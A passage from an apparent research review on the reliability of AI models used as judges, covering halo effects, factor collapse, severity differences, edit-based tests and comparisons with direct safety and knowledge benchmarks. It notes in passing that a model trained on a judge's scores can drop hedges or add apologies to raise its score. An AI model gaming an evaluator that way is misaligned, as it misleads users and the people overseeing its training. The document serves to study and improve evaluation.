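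Xiao and colleagues measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each expert's scores for coherence correlated with that expert's scores for relevance at .65 to .71. This was nearly as high as the correlation between different experts' scores for coherence alone or relevance alone (.69 to .81). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic despite instructions to rate two.

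In the published matrix, one expert's coherence scores correlated on average .65 with a different expert's relevance scores, almost the same as the .67 average when one expert gave both. An individual expert's halo effect therefore explains very little of the correlation. Either the models that wrote coherent summaries also wrote relevant ones, or all three experts conflated the two attributes in the same way.

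GPT-4's scores distinguished less between attributes than the experts' scores did. Its correlations between different attributes averaged .71, compared with .42 to .52 for the individual experts. Its coherence and relevance scores correlated at .90, which means they put about 95 per cent of pairs of models in the same order.

| GPT-4's score for | With experts' scores for the same attribute | Highest with experts' scores for another attribute | Highest with GPT-4's own scores for another attribute |
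|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Fluency | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Only the consistency scores pass both comparisons, and they pass the second by just 0.01. GPT-4's coherence scores agreed more closely with the experts' fluency and relevance ratings than with their coherence ratings, so a developer who used those scores to find the most coherent summariser would have been measuring something more general.

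The 17 models form only 136 pairs, and a difference of about seven pairs separates a correlation of .65 from one of .75. Individual failures in the table could therefore be due to chance. The higher correlations throughout GPT-4's scores are harder to attribute to chance, since GPT-3.5's averaged .73.

### Five criteria in one reply

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges distinguish between criteria on Arena-Hard-Auto, the 500-question chatbot benchmark described earlier. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) compared each tested model's answers with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one reply. In the researchers' standard setting, the average rank correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They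 call this "factor collapse" and argue that it undermines any claim that the benchmark measures five separate criteria.

The scores probably do overlap too much, but the 0.93 correlation is weak evidence of how much of the overlap is due to a halo effect. If the correlations were calculated across whole models, as seems likely, even a perfect judge might have produced high ones, because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent sentence will lose on correctness, completeness and style. The study had no human scores for the five criteria, so it had no second method for estimating the true correlations.

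Some of the overlap also comes from the rubric itself. Its definition of correctness covers typos and compliance with instructions about style and formatting. According to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge that followed the rubric faithfully would therefore give related scores.

#### Do the criteria explain the verdict?

In a second analysis, Feuer and colleagues predicted each overall verdict from the same judge's five criterion scores. They first used a weighted sum of the scores, then added squares and products to allow for more complicated combinations. The share of variance left unexplained indicates how far a judge's verdicts depart from its own criteria.

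| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0 to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4 to 90.5% |

These figures suggest that a judge's overall verdict does not always combine the attributes in its rubric. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, all five criterion scores together could hardly predict which answer the judge would prefer.

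The unexplained part may arise because the judge responds to something outside the rubric, or because its verdicts are partly random. The prompt also tells the judge to decide how much each criterion matters for each task. If correctness decides a maths question and style decides a poem, one formula for all questions will fit badly even when the judge follows its instructions. But different weights can change the verdict only when the criteria favour different answers, so reweighting is unlikely to explain 90 per cent.

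Failed replies may account for some of the unexplained share. The researchers recorded no preference when they could not extract a score, which was the case for about 13 to 17 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the two settings they used for this analysis. But failures can't account for all of it, because QwQ-32B's unexplained share was about 60 per cent both in a setting where 5 per cent of its scores were missing and in one where less than 1 per cent were. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety score in a third of its judgments, so these were recorded as no preference.

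The criteria agree closely with one another but explain little of the verdicts, probably because the agreement was measured on averaged scores and the verdicts are single judgments. Averaging a model's scores over 500 questions removes most of the noise in single judgments and leaves a general ranking of models that every criterion shares. Similarly, when the researchers converted the verdicts into the benchmark's usual rankings, the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variation. Feuer and colleagues say that this conversion hides uncertainty. That is true for anyone using the judge to choose between two answers, but someone comparing models may reasonably want the noise averaged out.

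The researchers also had the judges score criteria in isolation. Absolute scores changed a great deal but the models' rankings stayed largely the same, so the researchers concluded that scoring the criteria together did not cause the problem. Stable rankings support that conclusion for comparisons of models, but they don't show whether scoring in isolation helped a judge tell two criteria apart in a single answer.

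### Separating halo from true correlation

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), a pre-registered audit of AI essay markers, tried to measure halo itself. Twelve judges from four providers marked 2,377 essays, most of them three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from a public collection called ASAP. The ENEM rubric has five competencies, each worth up to 200 points.

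The judges' marks for different competencies correlated .48 to .79. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so Sunkavalli did not count these figures as halo. Instead he fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing human examiners:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ(k)

The left side is the log odds that a judge gives mark k instead of the next mark down. On the right, θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for which of the three markings the mark comes from, and τ(k) the difficulty of reaching mark k. The model estimates θ from all the raters together. The residual is the mark a judge gave minus the mark the model predicts, and it shows where the judge departed from what the essay's general quality would suggest.

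Halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies. If a judge scores both an essay's grammar and its argument higher than expected, both residuals rise. Halo averaged .26 across the 12 judges and ranged from .15 to .49, far below the raw correlations.

The method removes true correlation, but it may also remove some halo. If every judge overrates polished essays, the model treats polish as part of θ, and the error leaves no residual. The measure therefore captures one judge's own bias better than bias that all the judges share.

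#### Why the comparison with humans reversed

Sunkavalli predicted that AI judges would show more halo than trained human raters. His first test compared the judges' halo on the ENEM essays with human raters' halo on two sets of ASAP essays. The human average was .148, and the judges' figure was higher by slightly more than the .10 margin he had set in advance.

But the two groups had marked different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics. After seeing the result, he collected 7,700 more judgments so that the AI judges and the human raters had scored the same ASAP essays on the same traits, and he analysed them together:

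| ASAP essays | AI judges' halo | Two human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

In the joint model, the human raters generally showed more halo, and no judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. The raters' halo ranged from .36 to .59 in this model but from .00 to .26 in a model fitted to human marks alone, although their marks were the same in both.

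A likely reason is that 11 AI judges outnumber two people when the joint model estimates an essay's quality. If a person thinks better of an essay than the AI judges do, all of that person's trait scores will exceed the prediction, and their residuals will correlate. This would count as halo even if the person were right. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved and acknowledges that he might not have run the second test if the first had gone against his prediction. His figures are not credible evidence that AI judges have more halo than trained people, and the reversal is a reason to distrust comparisons of halo between studies.

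#### Scoring each attribute in its own call

Sunkavalli also tested a simple remedy by having six of the cheaper judges mark 125 ENEM essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from .31 to .16.

Scores for two attributes can correlate more strongly when human raters give both in a single task. In a study of 125 people that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, observers who rated popularity and expansiveness in the same task gave scores that correlated .84 in one situation and .73 in another. When the two measures came from separate tasks, the correlations were .47 and .32.

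Some of the drop for the AI judges may be due to noise. A judge that scores high by chance on one run may raise all five marks in that reply, whereas the random errors in five separate requests are independent. Separate requests would therefore lower the correlation even if the same overall impression of the essay still influenced every mark. They also don't guarantee distinct scores, since G-Eval used separate prompts for coherence and relevance and the scores still correlated .90. The essay experiment was exploratory and measured only halo, so it doesn't show whether the separate marks were more accurate. Still, it gives developers a reason to try separate calls when they need to compare attributes.

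### Severity, which correlations cannot detect

By the usual standard, correlation with human marks, the 12 judges' total marks were nearly interchangeable (.47 to .56), but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Because correlation ignores constant differences, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have similar correlations with the human marks (.50 and .53) even though Llama averaged 30 points above those marks and Claude averaged 189 below.

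The two trained human raters of each ASAP set differed in average severity by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity among the judges was still 8 to 15 times that suggested by the gap between the two human raters.

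A judge's severity matters whenever a score has a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM scale, Amazon's Nova Lite would wrongly fail 56 per cent of all essays, taking the human marks as correct. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the model's harshness, then adjusted its other marks to correct for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10 per cent, but wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 per cent. The adjustment corrected the judge's average mark but not its disagreements with the human marks on particular essays.

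Repeating the judgments doesn't correct for a judge's severity either, because repetition averages out only the variation between runs, which was 7.8 per cent of the total variance. Differences between judges' average marks accounted for 16.7 per cent, and judges' differing reactions to particular essays for 14.3 per cent.

A correction for severity on one attribute may also be wrong for another. When the judges gave the ENEM essays a single overall mark instead of five competency marks, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Rewording the English rubric changed which judges were harshest, though rewording the Portuguese one mostly did not. Model updates also had large effects, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 marking 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If developers use quality scores to set a safety judge's threshold, the judge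 could therefore block far too much or far too little, even if it ranks answers correctly for safety.

### How halo can make a judge look reliable

Some statistics from psychology reward the very errors that make attributes hard to separate. In their index of validity, Feuer and colleagues gave judges credit for a high Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. When K items vary equally and have an average correlation of r, alpha is

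α = K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r)

Suppose a judge checks an answer against ten points. If its verdicts on the points have an average correlation of 0.10, alpha is about 0.53. If a general impression starts to influence all ten verdicts and the average correlation rises to 0.30, alpha rises to 0.81, and the judge looks more reliable because it distinguishes less between the points.

Zhu, whose September 2026 experiment found the same internal consistency in a judge's verdicts as in the correct ones, also observed a milder version of this effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's errors clustered within certain questions and answers, and its verdicts had an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.522. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates, alpha averaged 0.470. He notes that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate than another, even when both score the same benchmark.

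He examined two other statistics that testers can calculate without correct answers. Both resemble the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right. The dependability index compares scores' squared distances from the pass mark with and without measurement error. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often the decision would match the one that a much longer checklist would give. Zhu calculated both for Haiku's verdicts and for the correct verdicts on the same 180 answers:

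| Points needed to pass | Haiku's decisions that were right | Dependability: Haiku | Dependability: correct verdicts | Livingston-Lewis: Haiku | Livingston-Lewis: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A scorer that never erred would get a dependability of only 0.54 to 0.68, and at several pass marks the fallible judge's dependability was higher than the perfect scorer's. The formulas are correct, but they measure properties of the checklist and the set of answers, such as whether a different selection of points would change the result. A reader can easily mistake these for properties of the judge.

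Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts too, to show what a perfect scorer would get. The same precaution works for correlations between attributes. If a judge's quality and honesty scores correlate at 0.90, a developer can calculate the correlation between trustworthy quality and honesty labels for the same answers. A correlation near 0.90 would suggest that the attributes really are related in that set, while 0.40 would suggest a halo effect, unless noise in the labels explains the gap.

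With labels, the developer can also count the judge's errors directly, which is more useful than any reliability coefficient. Haiku credited answers with 10.4 per cent of the points they lacked but missed only 0.1 per cent of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist entries accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so the developer could start by rewriting those five.

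## Edits that change one attribute at a time

Quality and honesty tend to rise and fall together in ordinary answers, so it is hard to tell a halo effect from a true correlation. To separate the two, researchers can change only one attribute of an answer and have the judge score both versions. The honesty score should fall when the answer is made less honest and stay the same when only the writing is made worse.

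Take the two invented judges from the previous section, which nobody could tell apart from their scores alone. One measured honesty perfectly, while the other's honesty score was 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent honesty. Two edits are enough to distinguish them:

| Edit to an answer | Accurate judge's honesty score | Halo judge's honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality falls by 1 point, honesty stays the same | No change | −0.6 |
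| Honesty falls by 1 point, quality stays the same | −1 | −0.4 |

Each answer is compared only with an edited version of itself, so it doesn't matter how closely quality and honesty are related across the original answers. The method also needs no statistical model of halo, which is useful because Sunkavalli's estimates for the same human raters changed a great deal with the model he fitted. People only have to say which version is more honest, which is usually easier than scoring each one.

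For the warfarin question, a developer could start from the polished, true answer and make three edits:

| Edit | Quality | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tone, but say that normal doses are fine and give a false reason | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Remove the friendly tone and the layout, but keep every fact | Falls | No change | No change |
| Add a wrong date for when doctors began using warfarin | Little change | Falls | No change |

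The false assurance should lower both honesty and safety, so we can't use it to test whether a judge distinguishes the two. We can use the wrong date, because it is untrue but harmless. When one attribute is part of another, no edit can change the part alone. For example, bad grammar also makes a text less fluent by most definitions of fluency.

### Eighteen edits and eleven attributes

*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, traces this approach to Ribeiro and colleagues, who in 2020 tested language software with changes whose effect they could predict. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) published an early and detailed application to AI judges in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation, the writing of text by machines), but the judges they used are now long out of date.

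Hu and colleagues began by observing that GPT-3.5's scores for one attribute of the SummEval summaries sometimes correlated more closely with experts' ratings of a different attribute than with their ratings of the same one. They presented this as new, though Xiao and colleagues' 2023 matrix contains the same pattern for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's written explanations also covered other attributes when its instructions mentioned only one.

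To test whether the scores were mixed up, Hu and colleagues read about 300 papers and arranged 11 common attributes in a tree. For instance, grammaticality sits under fluency, fluency under readability, and readability under overall quality. An edit should lower the scores only for the attribute it targets and those above it. They devised 18 kinds of edit and applied each to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. One edit changes a summary to say that Josh will *not* call his friend Brian.

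Forty annotators checked which attributes each kind of edit affected. When they had the most detailed definitions, their pooled judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4 per cent of the time. But they saw edits of only four of the 1,000 texts, so the check is stronger evidence for the design of the edits than for the quality of the edited texts.

The judges scored each text from 1 to 5. The originals generally scored around 5, so the largest possible drop was about 4 points. These are some of GPT-3.5's average drops:

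| Edit | Targeted attribute | Drop in its score | Drop for an attribute the edit should not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | Non-contradiction: 1.22 |
| A statement that conflicts with the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | Grammaticality: 2.78 |
| Invented details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | Grammaticality: 0.41 |
| An inserted "not" or similar | Non-contradiction | 0.61 | Grammaticality: 0.22 |
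| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | Grammaticality: 0.17 |
| A deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | Grammaticality: 0.02 |

When a summary was edited to contradict its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar score by 2.78 points, although the edited version was as grammatical as the original. A true correlation between accuracy and grammar therefore can't explain the drop. Adding invented details affected the scores much more selectively, so GPT-3.5 could separate some attributes from others.

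Small score drops matter as much as large ones when reusing a judge for another attribute. GPT-3.5 lowered its scores sharply for misspelling but hardly at all for missing information, and validating it on grammar would not have revealed that weakness. An inserted "not" lowered the score by only 0.61 points, though one such word can reverse the meaning of medical advice.

GPT-4 was better at lowering the targeted score but worse at keeping the others unchanged, especially after edits that added grammatical errors or contradictions. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both counts and barely distinguished the attributes.

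GPT-3.5 responded in much the same way whether Hu and colleagues described the criterion with a bare term, a short definition, a long definition or a description of each score. The judges overreacted to bad grammar and contradictions even when the criterion was left empty. Telling them to consider only the stated criterion improved their scoring only slightly and inconsistently. At least for these judges, the rubric's wording did not reliably show what the score measured.

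*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this experiment among its reasons for having judges assess one criterion at a time. But Hu and colleagues had already given their judges only one attribute per prompt, and the judges still mixed attributes up. Separate requests may reduce halo, as they seemed to do for essay marks.

### Holding still and moving

A judge can fail an edit test in two ways. It can change its verdict when the attribute hasn't changed, or keep its verdict when the attribute has. Chen and colleagues, whose August 2026 experiment on scientific claims appeared briefly in the first section, argue that researchers have mostly looked for the former. They measure both:

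S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

They call S invariance and R sensitivity. Whether an edit is relevant depends on the attribute. Making a sentence more formal is relevant to its tone but not to whether its evidence supports it.

Neither S nor R can be inferred from the other. A judge that approves everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Even years of evidence that judges ignore length or layout therefore can't establish that they respond to honesty. Averaging the two figures would give both of these useless judges 0.5, the same as a judge that scored 0.5 on each.

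#### Who decides that a claim has changed

The attribute in this experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them, but people decided whether an edit had changed the claim. Three annotators each labelled all 478 sentence pairs. They saw the evidence and the two sentences in random order, without knowing which was edited, and had to quote the words that went too far. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.2 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that a majority of annotators read as intended, and dropped any type of edit on which agreement was below 75 per cent. That left 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones.

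An earlier version of the procedure shows why a model couldn't make the decision. An edit passed only if the checking model agreed that it made the claim go further, and the model rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more forceful. It described each change in its notes but wrote that the change didn't matter. If the researchers had kept that rule, the judges would have been tested only on edits that a language model could already recognise.

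#### The results

The judges gave graded scores, which Chen and colleagues converted to verdicts with their own cut-offs, chosen so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. The first section gave the averages, 0.945 for S and 0.319 for R, but the judges varied widely:

| Judge | S (invariance) | R (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
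| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

On average, the judges responded to overreach nearly six times as often as to harmless rewording, but they missed about two thirds of the overreach. R counts a change in either direction, so a judge may have preferred the overreaching version in some of the cases counted as caught.

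Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but the least consistent. When it regraded a sentence, it gave the same grade only 41 per cent of the time. GLM 4.7 Flash repeated its grades 98 per cent of the time but missed five in six of the relevant changes, so consistency was a poor basis for choosing a judge here.

The ranking in the table is not quite fair, because GLM 4.7 Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, so the researchers couldn't trade some of its invariance for sensitivity as they could with other judges. All seven models come from the smaller or cheaper end of their makers' ranges, and a stronger model might have a much higher R. Chen and colleagues predict that combining several judges, or several runs of one judge, would raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this.

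#### Wider claims and stronger claims

The relevant edits made claims overreach in two ways. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in older patients." Changing "older patients" to "patients of all ages" widens the claim's scope. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" leaves the scope unchanged but strengthens the claim's commitment by removing the hedge.

All seven judges were better at detecting edits that widened a claim's scope than edits that made it stronger, though for one judge the difference was negligible. Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. Judges responded most often when an edit extended a claim to a neighbouring field or changed "some" to "all" (0.445 for each), and least often when it deleted a hedge (0.210). The annotators agreed about equally well on both groups of edits, so the edits to strength weren't harder for people to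 recognise.

The line between the groups is debatable. Chen and colleagues classify deleting the conditions under which an effect occurred as strengthening, but it arguably widens the claim too. Judges detected these deletions 37.9 per cent of the time, and counting them as scope edits would increase the gap from 0.12 to about 0.16. Under either grouping, the judges were weak at detecting changes to words such as "may" and "substantially", which convey how certain or how strong a claim is.

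Hedging matters for honesty because a model can mislead people without inventing anything. Removing "probably" from "Low doses are probably safe for you" takes away a reason to ask a pharmacist. If an honesty judge misses the difference, a model trained on its scores can drop its hedges without lowering its score. Human ratings may not correct the problem, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more factual errors when answers sounded assertive.

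The paper's abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but stronger. The main text lists this as a prediction that the researchers haven't yet measured.

### Apologies and safety scores

Safety judges may learn to react to irrelevant wording, such as apologies. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so in most collections of answers an apology is a good sign of safety. A judge that had learned only to look for apologies would agree with human ratings on such a collection.

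*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 now-superseded judges by adding surface features to answers about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. In one test, a judge compared an answer with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The correct verdict was a tie, but nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time.

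That test exaggerates the practical effect, because the apology was the only difference between the answers. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. This is still larger than many of the gaps developers report between models. Swapping the order of the answers changed win rates by up to 29 points, while rewording answers at greater length had little effect.

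The judges agreed with human safety ratings 62 to 71 per cent of the time. Higher agreement did not reliably predict greater resistance to apologies and similar features. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most single judges but still responded to apologies and position.

The added wording hardly changed Command R Plus's verdicts in any of the edits. By itself, this is weak evidence that it was a good safety judge, because all the edits were irrelevant to safety. A judge that called every pair a tie would have scored perfectly on the comparison of copies.

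### Tests of more recent judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a public toolkit that combines relevant and irrelevant edits. The researchers tried it on four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none was reliable on every set of answers. Layout changes, such as extra blank lines, caused more errors on average than rewording did on two of the three sets where the researchers tried them.

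They also edited records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks to either break or satisfy the scoring rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the 16 records edited to break the rubric and 15 of the 16 edited to satisfy it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 14 and 12, respectively. Both judges therefore recognised 26 of the 32 records, with Gemini better on the first kind and Claude better on the second, but each difference was only three records. Most of the toolkit's other tests used ten samples.

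*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) seems to have found the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result. It tested language models on radiology reports containing errors of known types. The models flagged too many differences and had trouble telling clinically important errors from harmless variation. They missed wrong terminology more often than wrong locations or inserted negations, and they often misidentified an error's type.

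The two findings can be reconciled, since both stem from poor separation between changes that matter and changes that don't. Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept false alarms rare but led to missed changes.

### When an edit changes more than intended

All these results depend on each edit making the change it is labeled as making, and language models write most of the edits. GPT-4 produced 14 of Hu and colleagues' 18 kinds of edit. Dev and colleagues' reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that a model had altered to break the rubric, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with the task.

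Chen and colleagues also tried to make sentences longer without changing their meaning, but the model padded them with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something the evidence doesn't support. Annotators judged that 67.4 per cent of the first batch of 46 edits changed how much the sentence claimed. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't stop this. A simple program that rejected listed phrases reduced the figure to 10.9 per cent, but one annotator still thought that many of the added explanations changed the claim, and the researchers dropped the length edits. Without human checks, they would have counted a judge that detected these changes as unreliable.

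A clean edit may also differ from the mistakes that models make. If a developer inserts "not" into the warning about warfarin and leaves the explanation alone, the answer contradicts itself, and a judge can detect that without any information about the drugs. A model that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe would give a consistent answer with a plausible reason. Rewriting the explanation to match makes the test more realistic, but it changes more of the text, so other attributes are more likely to change too.

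The share of edits that a judge catches also doesn't predict how many faults it will catch in use. Chen and colleagues' 246 relevant edits were spread roughly evenly across seven types, while real answers may contain many dropped hedges and few wrongly widened populations. That mix would lower the share that these seven judges catch. Estimating the share caught in use requires answers that models produced in the ordinary way and an independent way to find out which are false or unsafe.

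## Quality scores compared with direct tests of safety and honesty

For some attributes, a test with known answers provides an independent check on the judge. A developer can ask a model questions whose answers experts have settled, or send it harmful requests and count how many it carries out. If the models that a quality judge rates higher also do better on these tests, quality scores are at least weak evidence about accuracy or safety.

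In the comparisons below, the judge mostly picks which answer is better overall, and a separate measure shows what else the preferred answers have in common. JudgeBench instead tests whether judges can pick the correct answer.

### Eight models on four leaderboards

Feuer and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2024, using models and judges that are now long out of date. They correlated the scores of eight leading models across four leaderboards. Two of these record preferences, with an AI judge choosing the better answer in Arena-Hard-Auto and people choosing it in Chatbot Arena. The other two, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM, use questions with known answers. The last column gives the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for each correlation, based on the sample of eight models.

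| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The judge's ranking was closer to the human ranking than to either set of test results. Human votes also matched the tests somewhat better than the judge did. The judge's correlation with HELM was lower than the 0.55 predicted by multiplying its correlation with human votes by the votes' correlation with HELM.

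Eight models are too few to establish much. The ranges are wide and overlap, so the true correlation with HELM could be close to the one with human votes, or it could be negative. All eight models were also strong, which tends to shrink correlations. According to the paper's abstract, judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. These figures don't support such a strong claim, because all are positive and none isolates safety or honesty.

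### Training that raised the judge's score

Feuer and colleagues' training experiments bear more directly on safety. They assembled SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests with about 152,000 questions, and divided it into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then tested versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each row shows a version first trained on a different set of example conversations.

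| Example conversations | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose in all three runs while knowledge fell, so the higher win rates did not reflect greater accuracy. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error.

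Safety is less clear. The judge's score rose by many more points than safety did, but one is a win rate against another model and the other is an average of test accuracies, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The directions are, and safety rose along with the judge's score in all three runs, most of all in the run where the judge's score rose most. (The paper elsewhere gives 46.8 instead of 48.5 for the last safety score, which would turn that small gain into a small loss.)

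Before DPO, however, the judge ranked the three starting models in the reverse of their order for safety, with Magpie first, UltraChat second and Tulu last. A developer could therefore have used the judge's score with some success to guess whether a round of DPO had made a model safer, but not to choose the safest starting model. More generally, the amount of example data predicted performance on all three direct measures but not the judge's score.

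Feuer and colleagues also tried five methods of preference training on the UltraChat model. The judge gave its highest score to the model trained with IPO, which did worst on knowledge and instruction following but best on safety. Across the five models, the judge's score correlates about 0.54 with safety and −0.69 with knowledge. Five closely related models are too few for either correlation to mean much alone, but the pattern matches the DPO runs.

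These results come from one small base model and one set of preference data. Feuer and colleagues note that earlier work found such losses of knowledge only in small models, and they did not test larger ones.

### Is knowledge a test of honesty?

Feuer and colleagues counted one model as more honest than another if and only if it did significantly better on tests of world knowledge. They acknowledged that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argued that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it.

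Their argument shows at most that telling the truth requires knowledge. A model that knows ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but tells the user the combination is safe, would pass a knowledge test and fail any reasonable test of honesty. A model that doesn't know and admits it would fail the knowledge test despite being honest. The knowledge tests also include coding, difficult maths and multi-step reasoning, so a model can raise its "honesty" score by improving at maths. The falling scores are therefore evidence that the judge missed a loss of capability, but they don't show whether the models became more willing to mislead people.

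Part of the measured loss of capability may be an artefact of formatting. Many of these tests accept an answer only if it matches the expected one exactly, and training can change how a model formats its answers. In one of Feuer and colleagues' checks, a small model's average score on LiveBench ranged from 3.8 to 14.1 depending on the markers used to separate the user's message from the model's reply. DPO wouldn't usually disrupt a model that much, but a drop of one or two points could include some formatting errors as well as forgotten facts.

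The safety score also has problems. About 45 per cent of the safety questions come from BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, and stereotyping is a different risk from helping someone build a weapon. Another test, WMDP, contains questions about hazardous subjects, and correct answers lower the safety score. This makes it slightly easier for a model's safety score to rise when its knowledge falls.

The direct tests used as a criterion also need validating. Comparing a model's answers with known answers shows only whether they are correct. Researchers still have to argue that being correct on those questions amounts to honesty or safety.

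### What moved the verdict

Feuer and colleagues examined what judges reward by having four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score responses on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Across the tested models, overall scores correlated 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The researchers concluded that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

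The correlations can't establish that. Each judge gave all its scores in one reply, so the near-perfect match with style could be a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality influences its other scores. Averages over whole models also hide how the scores relate in single judgments. In a separate analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, safety was almost independent of the other criteria. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style in single judgments, but only 0.14 between safety and style. Probably few of the benchmark's questions raised any safety issue, so most answers tied on safety and a handful of cases produced the 0.73.

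Feuer and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing every answer from the model with the highest judge score and having GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again.

| Edit | Loss in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Rude and sarcastic throughout | 96% |

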